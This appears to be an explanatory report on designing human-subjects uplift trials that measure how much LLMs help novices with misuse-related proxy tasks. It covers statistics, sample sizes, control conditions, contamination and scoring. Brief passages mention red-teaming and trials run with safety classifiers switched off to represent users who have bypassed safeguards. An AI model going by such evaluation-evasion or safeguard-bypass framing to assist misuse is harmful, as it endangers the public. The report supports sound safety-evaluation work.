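# Human-subjects uplift experiments for AI misuse: study designs, sample sizes, and between-subjects and within-subjects comparisons

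## What an uplift experiment measures

An uplift experiment measures how much an AI system helps people do something. Some participants attempt a task with the system (the AI arm), others attempt it without (the control arm), and the researchers compare the results. In misuse research, the system is usually a large language model (LLM). The task is a proxy, meaning a safe exercise that requires skills a harmful project would also need, such as planning a laboratory procedure. Many studies recruit novices, people with little or no training in the field, because a central worry is that AI will let them do what used to require an expert.

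Uplift is how much access to an AI system changes people's performance on a task, compared with a stated alternative such as the internet alone.

### A causal difference

A novice attempting a task has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the AI and Y(0) without it, each equal to 1 for success and 0 for failure. The effect of the AI on her is Y(1) − Y(0), which nobody can observe because she comes to the task fresh only once. An experiment can estimate the average effect over a group, which is the success rate the group would have with the AI minus the rate the same group would have without it. Statisticians call this setup the potential outcomes framework.

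Comparing people who happen to use AI with people who don't will not give that average. Suppose the AI has no effect. Of 100 volunteers, 40 have some relevant background and succeed half the time, while the other 60 succeed one time in ten. If 30 of the experienced people and 20 of the others choose to use the AI, about 17 of the 50 AI users will succeed (15 + 2), against 9 of the 50 who went without (5 + 4). The AI users' success rate is nearly double only because more of them have relevant background.

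Random assignment removes this problem. It puts roughly equal numbers of experienced people in each arm, and does the same for motivated people and people with traits the researchers didn't think to ask about. The arms will still differ by chance, but researchers can use statistics to estimate how much chance could affect the result. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines adapted from medicine, psychology and neighbouring fields, calls random assignment the only credible method for estimating the effect of making AI available. That is a little overstated, since the same guidelines allow other designs where randomisation is infeasible, as long as researchers state the extra assumptions.

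The other half of the definition is the stated alternative. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. One of them pointed out that participants in a control arm always have some technology available. For example, programmers had autocomplete before they had AI coding assistants. The same model can therefore show a large uplift over a library, a smaller one over internet search and none over last year's model, so an uplift figure has no clear meaning unless the alternative is stated.

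Researchers disagree about the word "uplift". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* avoids it as a main term because it implies improvement, and prefers "treatment effect", which can be positive, zero or negative. Paskov and colleagues keep "uplift" but concede that it is a misnomer, since some studies find that AI access does not improve performance. In this report, uplift can be negative.

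### Benchmarks, red-teaming and studies of persuasion

Most tests of AI models involve no such comparison. In a benchmark, evaluators give the model a fixed set of questions and score its answers. There are no human participants and no control arm, so a model could answer every question correctly and still provide no uplift if people could quickly find the answers by searching.

A benchmark score is also a poor guide to what people will achieve with the model. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems, some with LLMs and some with the internet only. Those with LLMs were about four times as accurate, yet the models working alone often beat them, so the novices were not getting all they could from the models. The gap between benchmark scores and novices' results was wider in a physical laboratory.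 In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) chose their models partly for strong benchmark results, and found no significant difference between novices who had them and novices who had only the internet. Benchmarks could in principle also underestimate what people can achieve, as Zhang and colleagues note, because a person can question a model for hours and correct its mistakes, whereas most benchmarks allow it a single attempt.

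In red-teaming, people try by any means to get harmful or forbidden output from a model. Success shows that such output is possible, which is useful for finding weak safeguards. But because red-teamers look for the worst case and have no control arm, their results don't show how often an ordinary user would get the same output or whether that user could have managed without it.

Experiments on AI persuasion and fraud resemble uplift experiments, but their participants are typically the AI's targets. Researchers have run randomised trials of LLMs in political persuasion, which Hong and colleagues mention alongside trials in education and software development. Participants in a persuasion or fraud experiment read the AI's messages or talk with it, and researchers record whether they change their minds or part with their money. Such a trial can be just as rigorous as an uplift experiment, but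 it measures how susceptible people are to an AI. In an uplift experiment, participants stand in for the would-be wrongdoer, and researchers measure what they become able to do.

### The statistics, in one example

Suppose 100 novices take part, 50 in each arm, and 10 succeed without the AI while 20 succeed with it. Researchers commonly express the gap in one of three ways, using "risk", a term from medicine, to mean the chance of succeeding.

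| Measure | Calculation | Value | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | 40% − 20% | 20 percentage points | 2.5 to 37.5 points |
| Risk ratio | 40% ÷ 20% | 2 | 1.04 to 3.83 |
| Odds ratio | (20 ÷ 30) ÷ (10 ÷ 40) | 2.67 | 1.09 to 6.52 |

The risk difference is the number of extra successes, here 20 more for every 100 people with access. The risk ratio is the factor by which the success rate is multiplied, and it doesn't show the starting level. A rise from 1% to 2% also has a risk ratio of 2, though it means only one extra success per hundred people. The odds ratio compares the number of successes per failure in each arm. It is common in published results because logistic regression, a standard statistical model, produces it directly. It is also easy to misread: someone who takes 2.67 to mean "2.67 times as likely to succeed" overstates the effect by a third. The odds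 ratio and the risk ratio are nearly equal only when success is rare.

The confidence interval shows how far chance could have moved the result. If researchers repeated the experiment many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. The intervals in the table come from the usual large-sample formulas. In an experiment with 100 people, an apparent doubling is compatible with anything from almost no effect to nearly a fourfold increase.

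A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the AI made no difference. In this example, 30 of 100 people succeeded, 20 of them in the AI arm. If the same 100 people, including the 30 who succeeded, were split at random into two arms of 50, the AI arm would contain 20 or more of the successes about 2.4% of the time. The one-sided p-value, which counts only results in the AI's favour, is therefore 0.024. A two-sided test also counts equally uneven splits in the other direction, with 10 or fewer successes in the AI arm, and its p-value is 0.049. This procedure is called Fisher's exact test.

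Both results are "statistically significant" by the common convention of p below 0.05, though the second only barely. If one fewer person in the AI arm had succeeded, the two-sided p-value would have been 0.077, which is a good reason not to treat the 0.05 threshold as decisive. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a much stricter threshold of 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, always reported with an effect size and interval. The example would be far from meeting that threshold. One-sided tests suit researchers who only want to know whether AI makes people more capable, but they make the threshold easier to reach in that direction, so researchers who use one should commit to it before seeing the data.

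A high p-value is weak evidence that the AI made no difference. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, 4 of 77 participants in the AI arm completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of 76 in the control arm. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a one-sided p-value of 0.759. But the 95% interval for the ratio ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the main result alone was consistent with the AI more than doubling the completion rate or cutting it by three quarters.

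Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. If the true success rates are 20% and 40%, an experiment with 50 people per arm will reach two-sided significance with Fisher's test only about half the time. The rest of the time, researchers will report no significant uplift from a model that doubles the success rate. At this sample size, an observed gap must be around 20 percentage points or more to be significant, so the studies that do reach significance will overstate the effect on average. Experiments of this size are ordinary in the field. Among the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, the median had 110 participants, and sizes ranged from under 20 to nearly 5,000. Adding participants raises power, and the formulas for calculating how many are needed depend on the success rate researchers expect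 in the control arm.

All these numbers depend on the estimand, the exact quantity the study sets out to estimate, which is defined by the people, treatment, outcome and comparison. Suppose that 10 of the 50 people in the AI arm never opened the AI. The effect of offering access, called the intention-to-treat effect, is still 20 points, because that comparison counts everyone in the arm they were randomly assigned to. The effect on the 40 who used the AI is 20 ÷ 0.8 = 25 points, assuming that the offer alone did nothing for the other ten and that nobody in the control arm used AI. The first figure suits a question about making a model widely available, while the second comes closer to the case of a determined person who would certainly use it. Researchers who choose between them after seeing the data can pick whichever supports the conclusion they prefer.

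*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which grew out of developing a laboratory protocol, argues that uplift is not well defined until researchers have described an actor, including the actor's motives and resources. It also argues that a study should measure success at several points along a procedure instead of testing once whether uplift occurred. Measuring at several points can show where the AI helps, but it also makes a false positive more likely. With 12 independent outcomes and no real effect on any of them, the chance that at least one will have a p-value below 0.05 is about 46%. Researchers can limit this risk and still measure every outcome by naming one primary outcome in advance and treating the others as exploratory, or by correcting for the number of tests.

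### Why safety evaluators want the figure

AI developers publish safety frameworks that list the capabilities that would require them to add safeguards, and some of these frameworks define the danger level partly by how much a model helps people beyond existing tools. One example is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI (2026) still described as the foundation of its approach in May 2026. According to the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", relative to the tools available in 2021, that enables them to create known threats. "Counterfactual" here refers to Y(0) in the definition above, which a benchmark score cannot provide. Zhang and colleagues report that uplift trials with novices contributed to Anthropic's choice of stricter safeguards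 for its model Claude Opus 4.

Checking uplift against a precise threshold requires a precise estimate. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting dangerous-capability tests, includes a sample report for an imaginary model. In that report, a novice uplift of at least 30 percentage points is one of five signs of elevated concern. The 100-person example above gave an uplift of 20 points, with an interval from 2.5 to 37.5, so an evaluator could not tell whether the true uplift reached 30 points.

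### Different people, or the same people twice

In the example, each person worked either with the AI or without it, and the researchers compared the two groups. This is a between-subjects comparison. Hong and colleagues used this design in the laboratory. Its major advantage is that nobody in the control arm has learned anything from the study's AI. But people differ a great deal in ability and persistence, so a difference between two small groups may reflect who happened to be assigned to each.

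In a within-subjects comparison, the same people work both with and without the AI, and the researchers compare each person's results under the two conditions. This largely removes the effect of differences in ability between people, so a smaller study can be more precise. When the order of the conditions is randomized, the design is called a crossover. One drawback is that whatever a participant learns from the AI in the first round can carry over into the second. Participants also usually need a fresh task each time, and the tasks may differ in difficulty. Zhang and colleagues used both within-subjects and between-subjects comparisons in one study. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds alternated between working with and without LLMs on successive tasks over two months, while 47 people with scientific or technical training each worked under a single condition, most of them on one long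 programming task.

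## Choosing participants, tasks, control conditions and scoring

In both between-subjects and within-subjects studies, researchers must decide who takes part, what tasks they attempt, what the control arm may use, which model the AI arm gets and how to score the work. Each decision can raise or lower the measured uplift even if the AI's capabilities stay the same.

### Kinds of validity, and what practitioners report

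Methodologists usually sort mistakes in a study by the kind of validity they damage. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* uses a framework that Shadish, Cook and Campbell published in 2002. Construct validity means that the elements of a study represent what the researchers intend them to, for example that a quiz about laboratory work measures the ability to do it. Internal validity means that access to the AI caused the difference between the arms. External validity means that the effect would hold for other people, tasks, settings and models. The framework also includes statistical conclusion validity, which covers power and precision, and the guidelines add a principle of transparency. A flawlessly randomised trial with a badly chosen outcome gives, in the guidelines' phrase, "a credible answer to the wrong question", because strength in one area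 doesn't make up for weakness in another.

*RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail what 16 practitioners said about these problems in interviews. The researchers, led from the American policy institute RAND, approached 53 people and held the interviews in July and August 2025. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, so the interviews mostly reflect the views of people at universities and independent institutes.

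Of the 16 studies the interviewees discussed, 15 were randomised trials with at least two arms, one with an LLM and one without. The median number of participants was 110, and only three studies had more than 1,000. Six dealt with biology, and seven tried in some way to gauge worst-case misuse. Three will probably never be published, for proprietary or security reasons, so the published literature is incomplete. The table groups the interviewees' difficulties under ten headings and pairs each with remedies they proposed or already used.

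| Problem | Validity at risk | Remedies |
|---|---|---|
| The study answers a different question from the one decision-makers have | External | Shared task libraries, agreed control conditions |
| Tasks cover only part of the real activity | Construct | Shared task libraries, separate scores for sub-tasks |
| Ordinary tools now contain AI, so no control condition is obvious | Construct | Agreed control conditions for common settings |
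| Researchers cannot recruit the people who matter most | External | Natural experiments during phased product launches |
| Participants differ in skill with AI | Internal, external | Screening, training, stratified randomisation |
| The model changes during the study | Construct, internal | Fixed versions guaranteed by the developer |
| The control arm gets hold of AI, or of advice from it | Internal | Restricted devices, separation, amnesty |
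| Participants know whether they have AI | Internal, external | Blinded scorers and analysts |
| Secrecy limits what researchers publish | External | Advisory boards, restricted access to sensitive details |
| Results age quickly and are hard to compare | External | Versioned models, agreed baselines |

Some of these remedies work poorly for misuse research. A company that launches a product in phases can compare employees who already have it with those who don't, but a phased launch does not give researchers a comparison group of would-be attackers.

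### Stand-ins for malicious actors

Researchers cannot recruit people who intend serious harm and randomly assign them to study arms, so they use students, professionals or specialists instead. These participants differ from real attackers in motive, resources and patience. Cost also limits the choice. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed had used law students to study legal work because practising lawyers were too expensive.

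Experiments with novices test whether AI opens a field to newcomers, while experiments with trained people test whether it makes already capable people more dangerous. The results can differ a lot. Suppose AI access raises novices' success rate from 5% to 20% and trained people's from 60% to 65%. A sample with equal numbers of each would show an average uplift of 10 points, although novices gained 15 and trained people gained 5. Novices may not always gain more. Hong and colleagues suggest that a novice may fail to notice a wrong answer or not know what to ask next, whereas an expert can discard bad suggestions and use the good ones.

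Participants labelled "novices" vary widely in relevant experience. Hong and colleagues admitted people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory techniques, but half of the participants came from biological fields and most were undergraduates. Zhang and colleagues relied on self-reported backgrounds, and some of their biology novices had experience in evaluating language models or writing prompts for them. Biology students in a control arm probably start from a higher level, which leaves less room for the AI to help, and experienced prompters in an AI arm will probably get more out of the model.

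A harder problem is that a trial estimates an average, while, as Paskov and colleagues point out, decisions about misuse often depend on rare people. An average over 150 volunteers is little help in predicting what the most able and persistent one in a thousand would do with the same model.

### Skill with AI, and pay

An interviewee from an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a person who has never used generative AI will show little uplift, but might succeed after six months of learning to use it. Another interviewee complained that people conflate how well participants use AI for a task today with how well they would use it a few years after a model's release. A trial measures only the first, so if people are still learning to use these systems, its result will underestimate later uplift, even if the model never changes.

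Training is the usual way to reduce the gap. Hong and colleagues gave every participant four hours of instruction in using LLMs before randomisation. It matters both that the training came first and that everyone received it. If only the AI arm gets lessons, the measured uplift will combine the effects of the AI and the lessons, with no way to separate them.

In Hong and colleagues' eight-week trial, participants in the AI arm used anywhere from almost no tokens (word fragments) to 1.4 million, and 40% of them never uploaded an image. Heavier users did no better on the one task checked for this. Hong and colleagues took this as evidence against a simple rule that more use brings more success. But participants chose how much to use the models, and if those who were struggling asked for more help, that would hide a real benefit from heavier use.

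Researchers can also stratify participants by measuring their skill with AI in advance and randomising separately among people of similar skill. The 2026 guidelines recommend this, along with collecting all baseline measurements before anyone knows which arm they are in. Stratification keeps the arms comparable but does not make the participants resemble the people a safety evaluator worries about, so researchers still have to choose how skilled the sample should be.

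Pay raises a similar difficulty. An hourly wage keeps people coming to sessions but gives them little reason to succeed, while a bonus for success makes participants more like a motivated attacker but also gives the control arm a reason to cheat. Hong and colleagues paid by the hour, with a bonus for completing the protocol. Zhang and colleagues gave most of the written tasks to in-person staff who were paid by the hour with no reward for performance, and argued that these staff had little or no incentive to use AI secretly. The staff also had little financial incentive to work hard. Low effort could distort the measured uplift in either direction, because an unmotivated person with a chatbot may paste in a good answer without effort, or may not bother to open the chatbot. The 2026 guidelines therefore advise researchers to log active time, revisions and queries in both arms, and to report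 results with and without an adjustment for time spent.

### Proxy tasks

A safe task always leaves out part of the harmful project. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues, who was running a cybersecurity study, worried about whether its practice environments resembled real networks, and asked "who cares about the uplift that's given" if they didn't. Another interviewee stressed that a study has to pick one route through a misuse scenario to be feasible. Finding no uplift on that route does not rule out uplift on other routes.

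Uplift on a single step is also hard to translate into uplift on a whole project. Suppose a project has five steps, a person succeeds at each half the time, and AI raises that to 60%. If success at each step is independent of the others, the chance of completing all five rises from 3.1% to 7.8%, so a risk ratio of 1.2 per step becomes 2.5 for the project. In practice, someone who is good at one step is usually good at the next, which reduces the compounding. And if the project has a sixth step that nobody in the target population can do, with or without AI, uplift on the other five doesn't change the outcome. Hong and colleagues left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, simplified some tasks, and did not ask participants to join the steps together, so they claim only to have measured discrete skills.

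The materials researchers give participants can also affect the results. For one long virology exercise, Zhang and colleagues gave both arms the published paper on which it was based. Participants could then read the paper instead of searching for the information, a task AI might have helped with. The arms scored about the same, 0.58 without AI and 0.53 with it, and the researchers suspect that handing out the paper is the reason. Other possible explanations are that the models did not receive the paper, that some of them refused requests, and that the instructions to participants accidentally lacked a required section. The null result on that task is therefore weak evidence about the AI.

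Tasks that are too hard or too easy can hide the effect of AI. A floor effect occurs when nearly everyone fails. If 1% of participants succeed without AI and 3% succeed with it, AI has tripled the success rate, but arms of 50 people would average only 0.5 and 1.5 successes. A ceiling effect occurs when nearly everyone succeeds. Because no success rate can exceed 100%, the risk ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by the control arm's rate. If half the control arm completes a task, AI can at most double the success rate.

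Piloting is the standard protection against both, though it can mislead. Hong and colleagues planned for 18.8% of the control arm to complete the main sequence, partly on the basis of pilot simulations, but only 6.6% did. Scoring intermediate steps helps, because participants who never finish still provide information. One interviewee suggested trying out a protocol on AI agents first. This is cheap and may expose tasks with unintended shortcuts, but agents won't necessarily get stuck where people do.

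Deadlines also need attention, because an AI that only makes people faster will show a large uplift under a tight deadline and none under a generous one. Zhang and colleagues allowed up to 13 hours for their longest tasks, and Hong and colleagues gave participants 39 sessions of four hours. A real attacker may have years, so uplift that comes entirely from speed may matter less outside the study.

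### What the control arm may use

The choice of control can change the result more than any other decision. In a hypothetical task, 10% of people succeed using an internet without AI, 18% using today's internet with AI answers in the search results, 26% using last year's model, and 30% using the new model under test. The new model's uplift is 20, 12 or 4 percentage points, depending on which of the first three groups is the control. If 45% succeed when they can ask a human expert, the new model's uplift over the expert is minus 15 percentage points.

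Different control conditions can each be valid, depending on what the study is meant to measure. If a framework defines danger relative to the tools of 2021, the control arm should have no AI. A developer who wants to measure the risk added by a new release should compare it with models that are already public. Control arms vary widely in practice. Paskov and colleagues heard of some with only basic internet search, some with other software, and some with access to human experts.

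Comparing each model only with its predecessor can miss a gradual increase in success. If five successive models each add 4 points, five studies may each report nothing notable even though success has risen by 20 points in total. One interviewee called this a "boiling frog" problem. A fixed reference point avoids it, but the comparison becomes less realistic every year as the old conditions disappear.

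AI-free web searches are disappearing because search engines now show AI-written answers above their results. Zhang and colleagues told control participants to search through Google's "Web" tab, which leaves those answers out, while Hong and colleagues used firewalls. Neither method removes ordinary web pages written with a chatbot. Hardly anyone outside a study uses the internet under these restrictions, so a comparison with such a control group will tend to overstate what a model adds to the tools people have today.

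Hong and colleagues also barred participants in both arms from emailing, messaging or posting questions on forums. This made the experiment cleaner by preventing help from outside experts, but it left the LLM as the only source that could answer participants' questions, whereas a real novice could also ask people. The restriction probably favoured the AI arm, though it is unclear by how much.

Finally, the arms should differ only in access to the AI. If the AI arm gets a well-organised workspace and the control arm gets a bare browser, part of the measured uplift comes from the workspace. The 2026 guidelines recommend giving both arms the same interface, with the AI features disabled for the controls.

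### Which model, with which safeguards

The treatment in an uplift study is a model version together with its safety filters, any tools attached to it, and the instructions participants get about using it. Zhang and colleagues encouraged participants in the AI arm to use the models, which should give a higher estimate of uplift than just making the models available.

Safeguards are meant to reduce uplift. A study that leaves them on estimates the uplift from the released product as ordinarily used, while a study that switches them off better represents someone who has bypassed them. Hong and colleagues ran their trial without safety classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests and answers. Zhang and colleagues left the safeguards in place, and about 90% of participants with LLM access gave no sign of having had trouble with them. This suggests that the safeguards did little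 to hinder those participants, but a lack of complaints is indirect evidence. Comparing two AI arms, one with safeguards and one without, would measure the effect directly.

Models also change while a study is running. An interviewee described a system that ran code and installed software when his team designed its experiment, but later began to refuse much more often under the same name. Paskov and colleagues explain that if the whole AI arm gets the new version on the same day, the comparison between arms can still be fair, but it now measures the effect of a changing system over a period. If some participants work with the old version and others with the new, the study mixes two treatments.

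Both biology studies added models partway through to keep up with what an attacker could obtain. In the laboratory trial, all participants worked over the same eight weeks, so everyone in the AI arm gained access to each new model at the same time. The last model was added in the final week. Zhang and colleagues added Claude Opus 4 halfway through data collection. Only 11% of participants used it, and the researchers found no significant effect on the results. The alternative is to freeze one version for the whole study, but this requires the developer's cooperation, and the model may be out of date by the time the results appear. Unlike a benchmark, a trial needs new participants to test the next model.

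### Contamination

Contamination is much easier in an AI trial, where control participants need only a phone to use AI, than in a drug trial, where control patients generally have no way to get the drug. AI can also affect the control arm indirectly, when someone in the AI arm passes on a tip. Researchers call this spillover.

Both usually shrink the measured effect. Let *a* be the share of the AI arm that uses the AI and *c* the share of the control arm that does. If use has the same average effect in both arms, and assignment alone has none, then

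measured difference = (*a* − *c*) × effect of use.

In the earlier example with 50 people per arm, 80% of the AI arm used the AI, and using it raised success by 25 points, so the measured difference was 20 points. If 10% of the controls had also used the AI, the difference would have been 17.5 points. If 40% had, it would have been 10 points, and a study of that size would usually have failed to detect it. This contamination is dangerous for a safety evaluator because it makes the model look less helpful than it is.

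The practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues described several ways to prevent or detect LLM use in the control arm. Researchers can issue locked-down laptops, block sites on the network, and keep the arms in separate rooms or on separate schedules. They can also monitor the control arm for LLM use and, when the study ends, ask participants to admit to breaking the rules, with no loss of pay. In Hong and colleagues' exit survey, 4 of the 76 controls reported using AI tools to help with the study, in at most a quarter of their sessions. If those answers are complete, this use had little effect on the result. Zhang and colleagues logged every request on the platform they provided, but acknowledge that they could not see what participants did elsewhere.

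Excluding control participants who admit to using AI can inflate the measured uplift. They may be the most resourceful members of their arm, and without them the control arm would look weaker than it was. It is sounder to keep everyone in the main analysis and then check whether excluding the rule-breakers changes the conclusion. Hong and colleagues did this and found that it did not.

Long studies in realistic settings give participants more chances to break the rules or swap advice. A two-hour session in a supervised room is easy to police, but it can't show what people would achieve over two months.

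### Blinding and scoring

Participants in an uplift study know which arm they are in, because a chatbot has no equivalent of the dummy pill that often hides this from patients in a drug trial. That knowledge can change how they work. Controls who feel unfairly treated may give up early, which inflates the measured uplift, while others may work harder to prove that they don't need AI, which shrinks it. People in the AI arm may put in extra effort because they expect to do well or, for the first few days, because the tool is new to them.

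Paskov and colleagues leave open whether such effects count as errors. People who use an AI outside a study also know they are using it, so any confidence this gives them is part of the AI's real influence. But control participants are disappointed only because of the study, so researchers have good reason to try to reduce that disappointment.

Discouragement can also make people drop out. If the controls who find the work hardest leave, those who remain are better than average and the measured uplift falls. The 2026 guidelines describe the same case but conclude that the effect would be inflated, which looks like a mistake. Hong and colleagues kept everyone in the arm to which they had been randomised, and counted the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as not having completed the tasks.

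Scorers and analysts can be blind even when participants can't. Hong and colleagues had staff assess samples without knowing which arm had produced them. The guidelines recommend stripping identifying details from written answers, shuffling them, and using graders who have no other role in the study. Two graders should also score some of the same answers, to check that they agree.

The style of a written response can still reveal which arm it came from. In Zhang and colleagues' study, responses from people with LLMs were about 38 words longer on average, and the share containing step-by-step lists was 22 percentage points higher. A grader who knows how chatbots write could often guess the arm, and might score the response higher or lower for its polish. Tasks with a fixed answer key, or with a physical result that an instrument can measure, largely avoid this problem, but scoring them this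 way can miss qualities that only a human reader would notice, such as whether a plan is coherent.

### Preregistration and ethics review

Researchers could steer the result by making many of the decisions above after seeing the data. Preregistration limits this by having them file their hypotheses, main outcome and analysis plan with a public registry before they start. It also gives outsiders a plan to check the study against, and McCaslin and colleagues warn that a developer's own trial may be worth less when third parties can't examine its methods.

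Hong and colleagues registered their trial before it began, but later replaced their planned statistical test because too few people had succeeded for it to be reliable. After the study ended, they also lowered the success threshold for one task because the original did not suit the small quantities of material they had supplied. They reported both changes, and made them before learning which participants were in which arm, so they could not have chosen the changes to favour either side.

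An ethics committee (an institutional review board in the United States) reviews the risks to participants and the consent process. Hong and colleagues obtained approval from one and told participants that they could withdraw and still be paid for the time they had spent. Misuse research also poses a risk to people outside the study, which an ordinary consent form doesn't address. The team chose low-risk materials, designed the tasks so that they did not build on one another biologically, and had an advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security consider whether publication was safe. Two of the trial's funders each had a representative on that board.

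The 2026 guidelines also suggest offering the control arm access to the AI after the study, as a courtesy. This is reasonable for a trial of a tutoring program but harder to justify when the AI is a model with its safety filters switched off.

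## How many participants a comparison of separate groups needs

The number of participants a between-subjects study needs depends on the size of the effect researchers want to detect, how much people's results vary, and how often the researchers are willing to be wrong. A false alarm is a significant result when the AI makes no difference, and its probability is called α (alpha). A miss is a non-significant result when the AI does help. Its probability is called β (beta), and power is 1 − β. By convention, many researchers set α at 5% and power at 80%.

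### When the outcome is a score

Suppose each participant gets a score, and scores vary equally in both arms. Even if the AI has no effect, the two averages will differ by chance. The typical size of that chance difference, called the standard error, is σ√(2/*n*), where σ is the standard deviation of the scores and *n* is the number of people in each arm. A two-sided test at the 5% level gives a significant result when the observed difference is more than *z*α = 1.96 standard errors from zero.

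A true difference of exactly 1.96 standard errors would not be enough, because the observed difference would then fall short of the cut-off half the time. To exceed it 80% of the time, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger. This second number is *z*β, and it rises to 1.28 for 90% power and 1.64 for 95%. Setting the true difference equal to *z*α + *z*β standard errors and solving for *n* gives

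*n* per arm = 2(*z*α + *z*β)² ÷ *d*²,

where *d* is the true difference in standard deviations. If *d* is 0.5, the average person in the AI arm does better than 69% of the controls. Detecting that takes 2 × 2.80² ÷ 0.25, or about 63 people per arm.

| True difference (*d*) | People per arm, α = 5% | People per arm, α = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 393 | 666 |
| 0.3 | 175 | 296 |
| 0.4 | 99 | 167 |
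| 0.5 | 63 | 107 |
| 0.8 | 25 | 42 |

All figures are for two-sided tests with 80% power. Because *d* is squared, halving the effect quadruples the number of people.

Researchers with a fixed budget can solve the formula for the minimum detectable effect. With 55 people per arm, half the 110 participants in Paskov and colleagues' median study, they can detect a difference of about 0.53 standard deviations. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises researchers without good earlier estimates to plan for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. Detecting an effect that small would take two to three times as many people, even at the ordinary 5% threshold.

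### When the outcome is success or failure

With a pass/fail outcome, the success rate itself determines how much results vary. If a proportion *p* succeeds, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at 50%. The same reasoning as before gives

*n* per arm = (*z*α + *z*β)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the success rates without and with AI.

In a laboratory trial run by the research organisation Active Site, for example, Hong and colleagues planned for 18.8% of controls and 40.4% of the AI arm to complete the main sequence of tasks, and wanted 90% power from a one-sided test at 5%. For those choices *z*α is 1.64 and *z*β is 1.28, and the square of their sum is 8.56. The formula gives 8.56 × (0.188 × 0.812 + 0.404 × 0.596) ÷ 0.216², or about 72 people per arm. Hong and colleagues planned for about 75, probably because they used a common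 refinement that pools the two arms when calculating the cut-off, which gives 75.

Only 6.6% of controls completed the sequence. To detect a doubling to 13.2%, the trial would have needed about 350 people per arm (8.56 × (0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868) ÷ 0.066²). The planned effect was also roughly a doubling, so nearly all of the fivefold increase in required sample size comes from the lower starting rate.

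| Control success rate | People per arm to detect a doubling | People per arm to detect a tripling |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,527 | 835 |
| 5% | 472 | 150 |
| 6.6% | 347 | 109 |
| 10% | 215 | 65 |
| 20% | 86 | 22 |

(One-sided α of 5%, 90% power.)

When success is rare, how well a study can estimate the ratio of success rates depends mainly on the number of successes, because failures carry little information about it. At the settings in the table, detecting a doubling takes between 20 and 26 expected successes in the control arm, and twice that in the AI arm, for any control rate up to 10%. If 1% of controls succeed, researchers need about 2,500 controls to expect 25 successes.

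A pass mark can also discard useful information. Detecting the effect of 0.5 standard deviations took 63 people per arm using the full scores. If those scores follow a bell curve, detecting the same effect takes about 100 people per arm when researchers record only whether each person beat the control arm's median, and about 183 when they set a pass mark that only 6.7% of controls reach. Scoring intermediate steps recovers some of this information, though those steps are further from the outcome that worries a safety evaluator.

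### The trouble with guessing the control rate

Researchers have to estimate the control group's success rate for the formula before anyone has attempted the task. Hong and colleagues based their estimate on pilot simulations, which put the chance of success without AI at 53%, 58.5% and 42% on the three tasks in the sequence. Multiplying those figures gives a 13% chance of succeeding at all three. They also assumed that people who succeeded at the first task would be more likely to succeed at the third, which raised the estimate to 18.8%. An error in any of these guesses affects the calculated sample size.

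Outside forecasters were closer, though still too optimistic. Subject-matter experts and "superforecasters" (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) predicted 12% without LLMs and 27% with them. A study planned on those numbers would have needed about 115 people per arm.

Even the finished trial gives only a rough estimate of the control rate for the next one. Five successes among 76 people are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 14%. Detecting a doubling would take nearly 900 people per arm at the lower end of that range and fewer than 150 at the upper end. A pilot with a dozen participants gives a much rougher estimate. Hong and colleagues suggest running larger pilots or giving participants more time to finish. Another option, common in medicine, is to check the overall success rate partway through, without looking at which arm the successes came from, and recruit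 more people if that rate is too low.

Researchers also have to decide what size of effect to plan for. Hong and colleagues planned for the effect they expected, an increase of 21.6 percentage points. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that misuse studies should instead plan for the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, and give a fivefold increase as an example. This is the better principle, because an effect can be smaller than expected and still matter. But a fivefold increase is so large that a small study could detect it. At a control rate of 6.6%, this would take about 53 people per arm with the 95% power that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend, while detecting a doubling would take about 526 per arm. A developer could therefore meet the standard with a small study by declaring that only very large effects are a concern.

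### One-sided tests, unequal arms and dropout

A one-sided test lowers *z*α from 1.96 to 1.64, which cuts the required sample by about 18% at 90% power. If Hong and colleagues had planned a two-sided test, they would have needed about 89 people per arm by the simple formula, compared with 72.

A study with unequal arms needs more participants than one with equal arms to have the same power. If one arm is *k* times the size of the other, the total must be multiplied by (1 + *k*)² ÷ 4*k*. A two-to-one split needs 12.5% more people in total, and a three-to-one split 33% more. Unequal arms can still be worthwhile if one arm is much cheaper to run, or if several comparisons share a control group. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, used such a design for a study at Amazon of chemical, biological, radiological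 and nuclear (CBRN) risks. They compared one group that had a model from the start with two groups that began with only a search engine.

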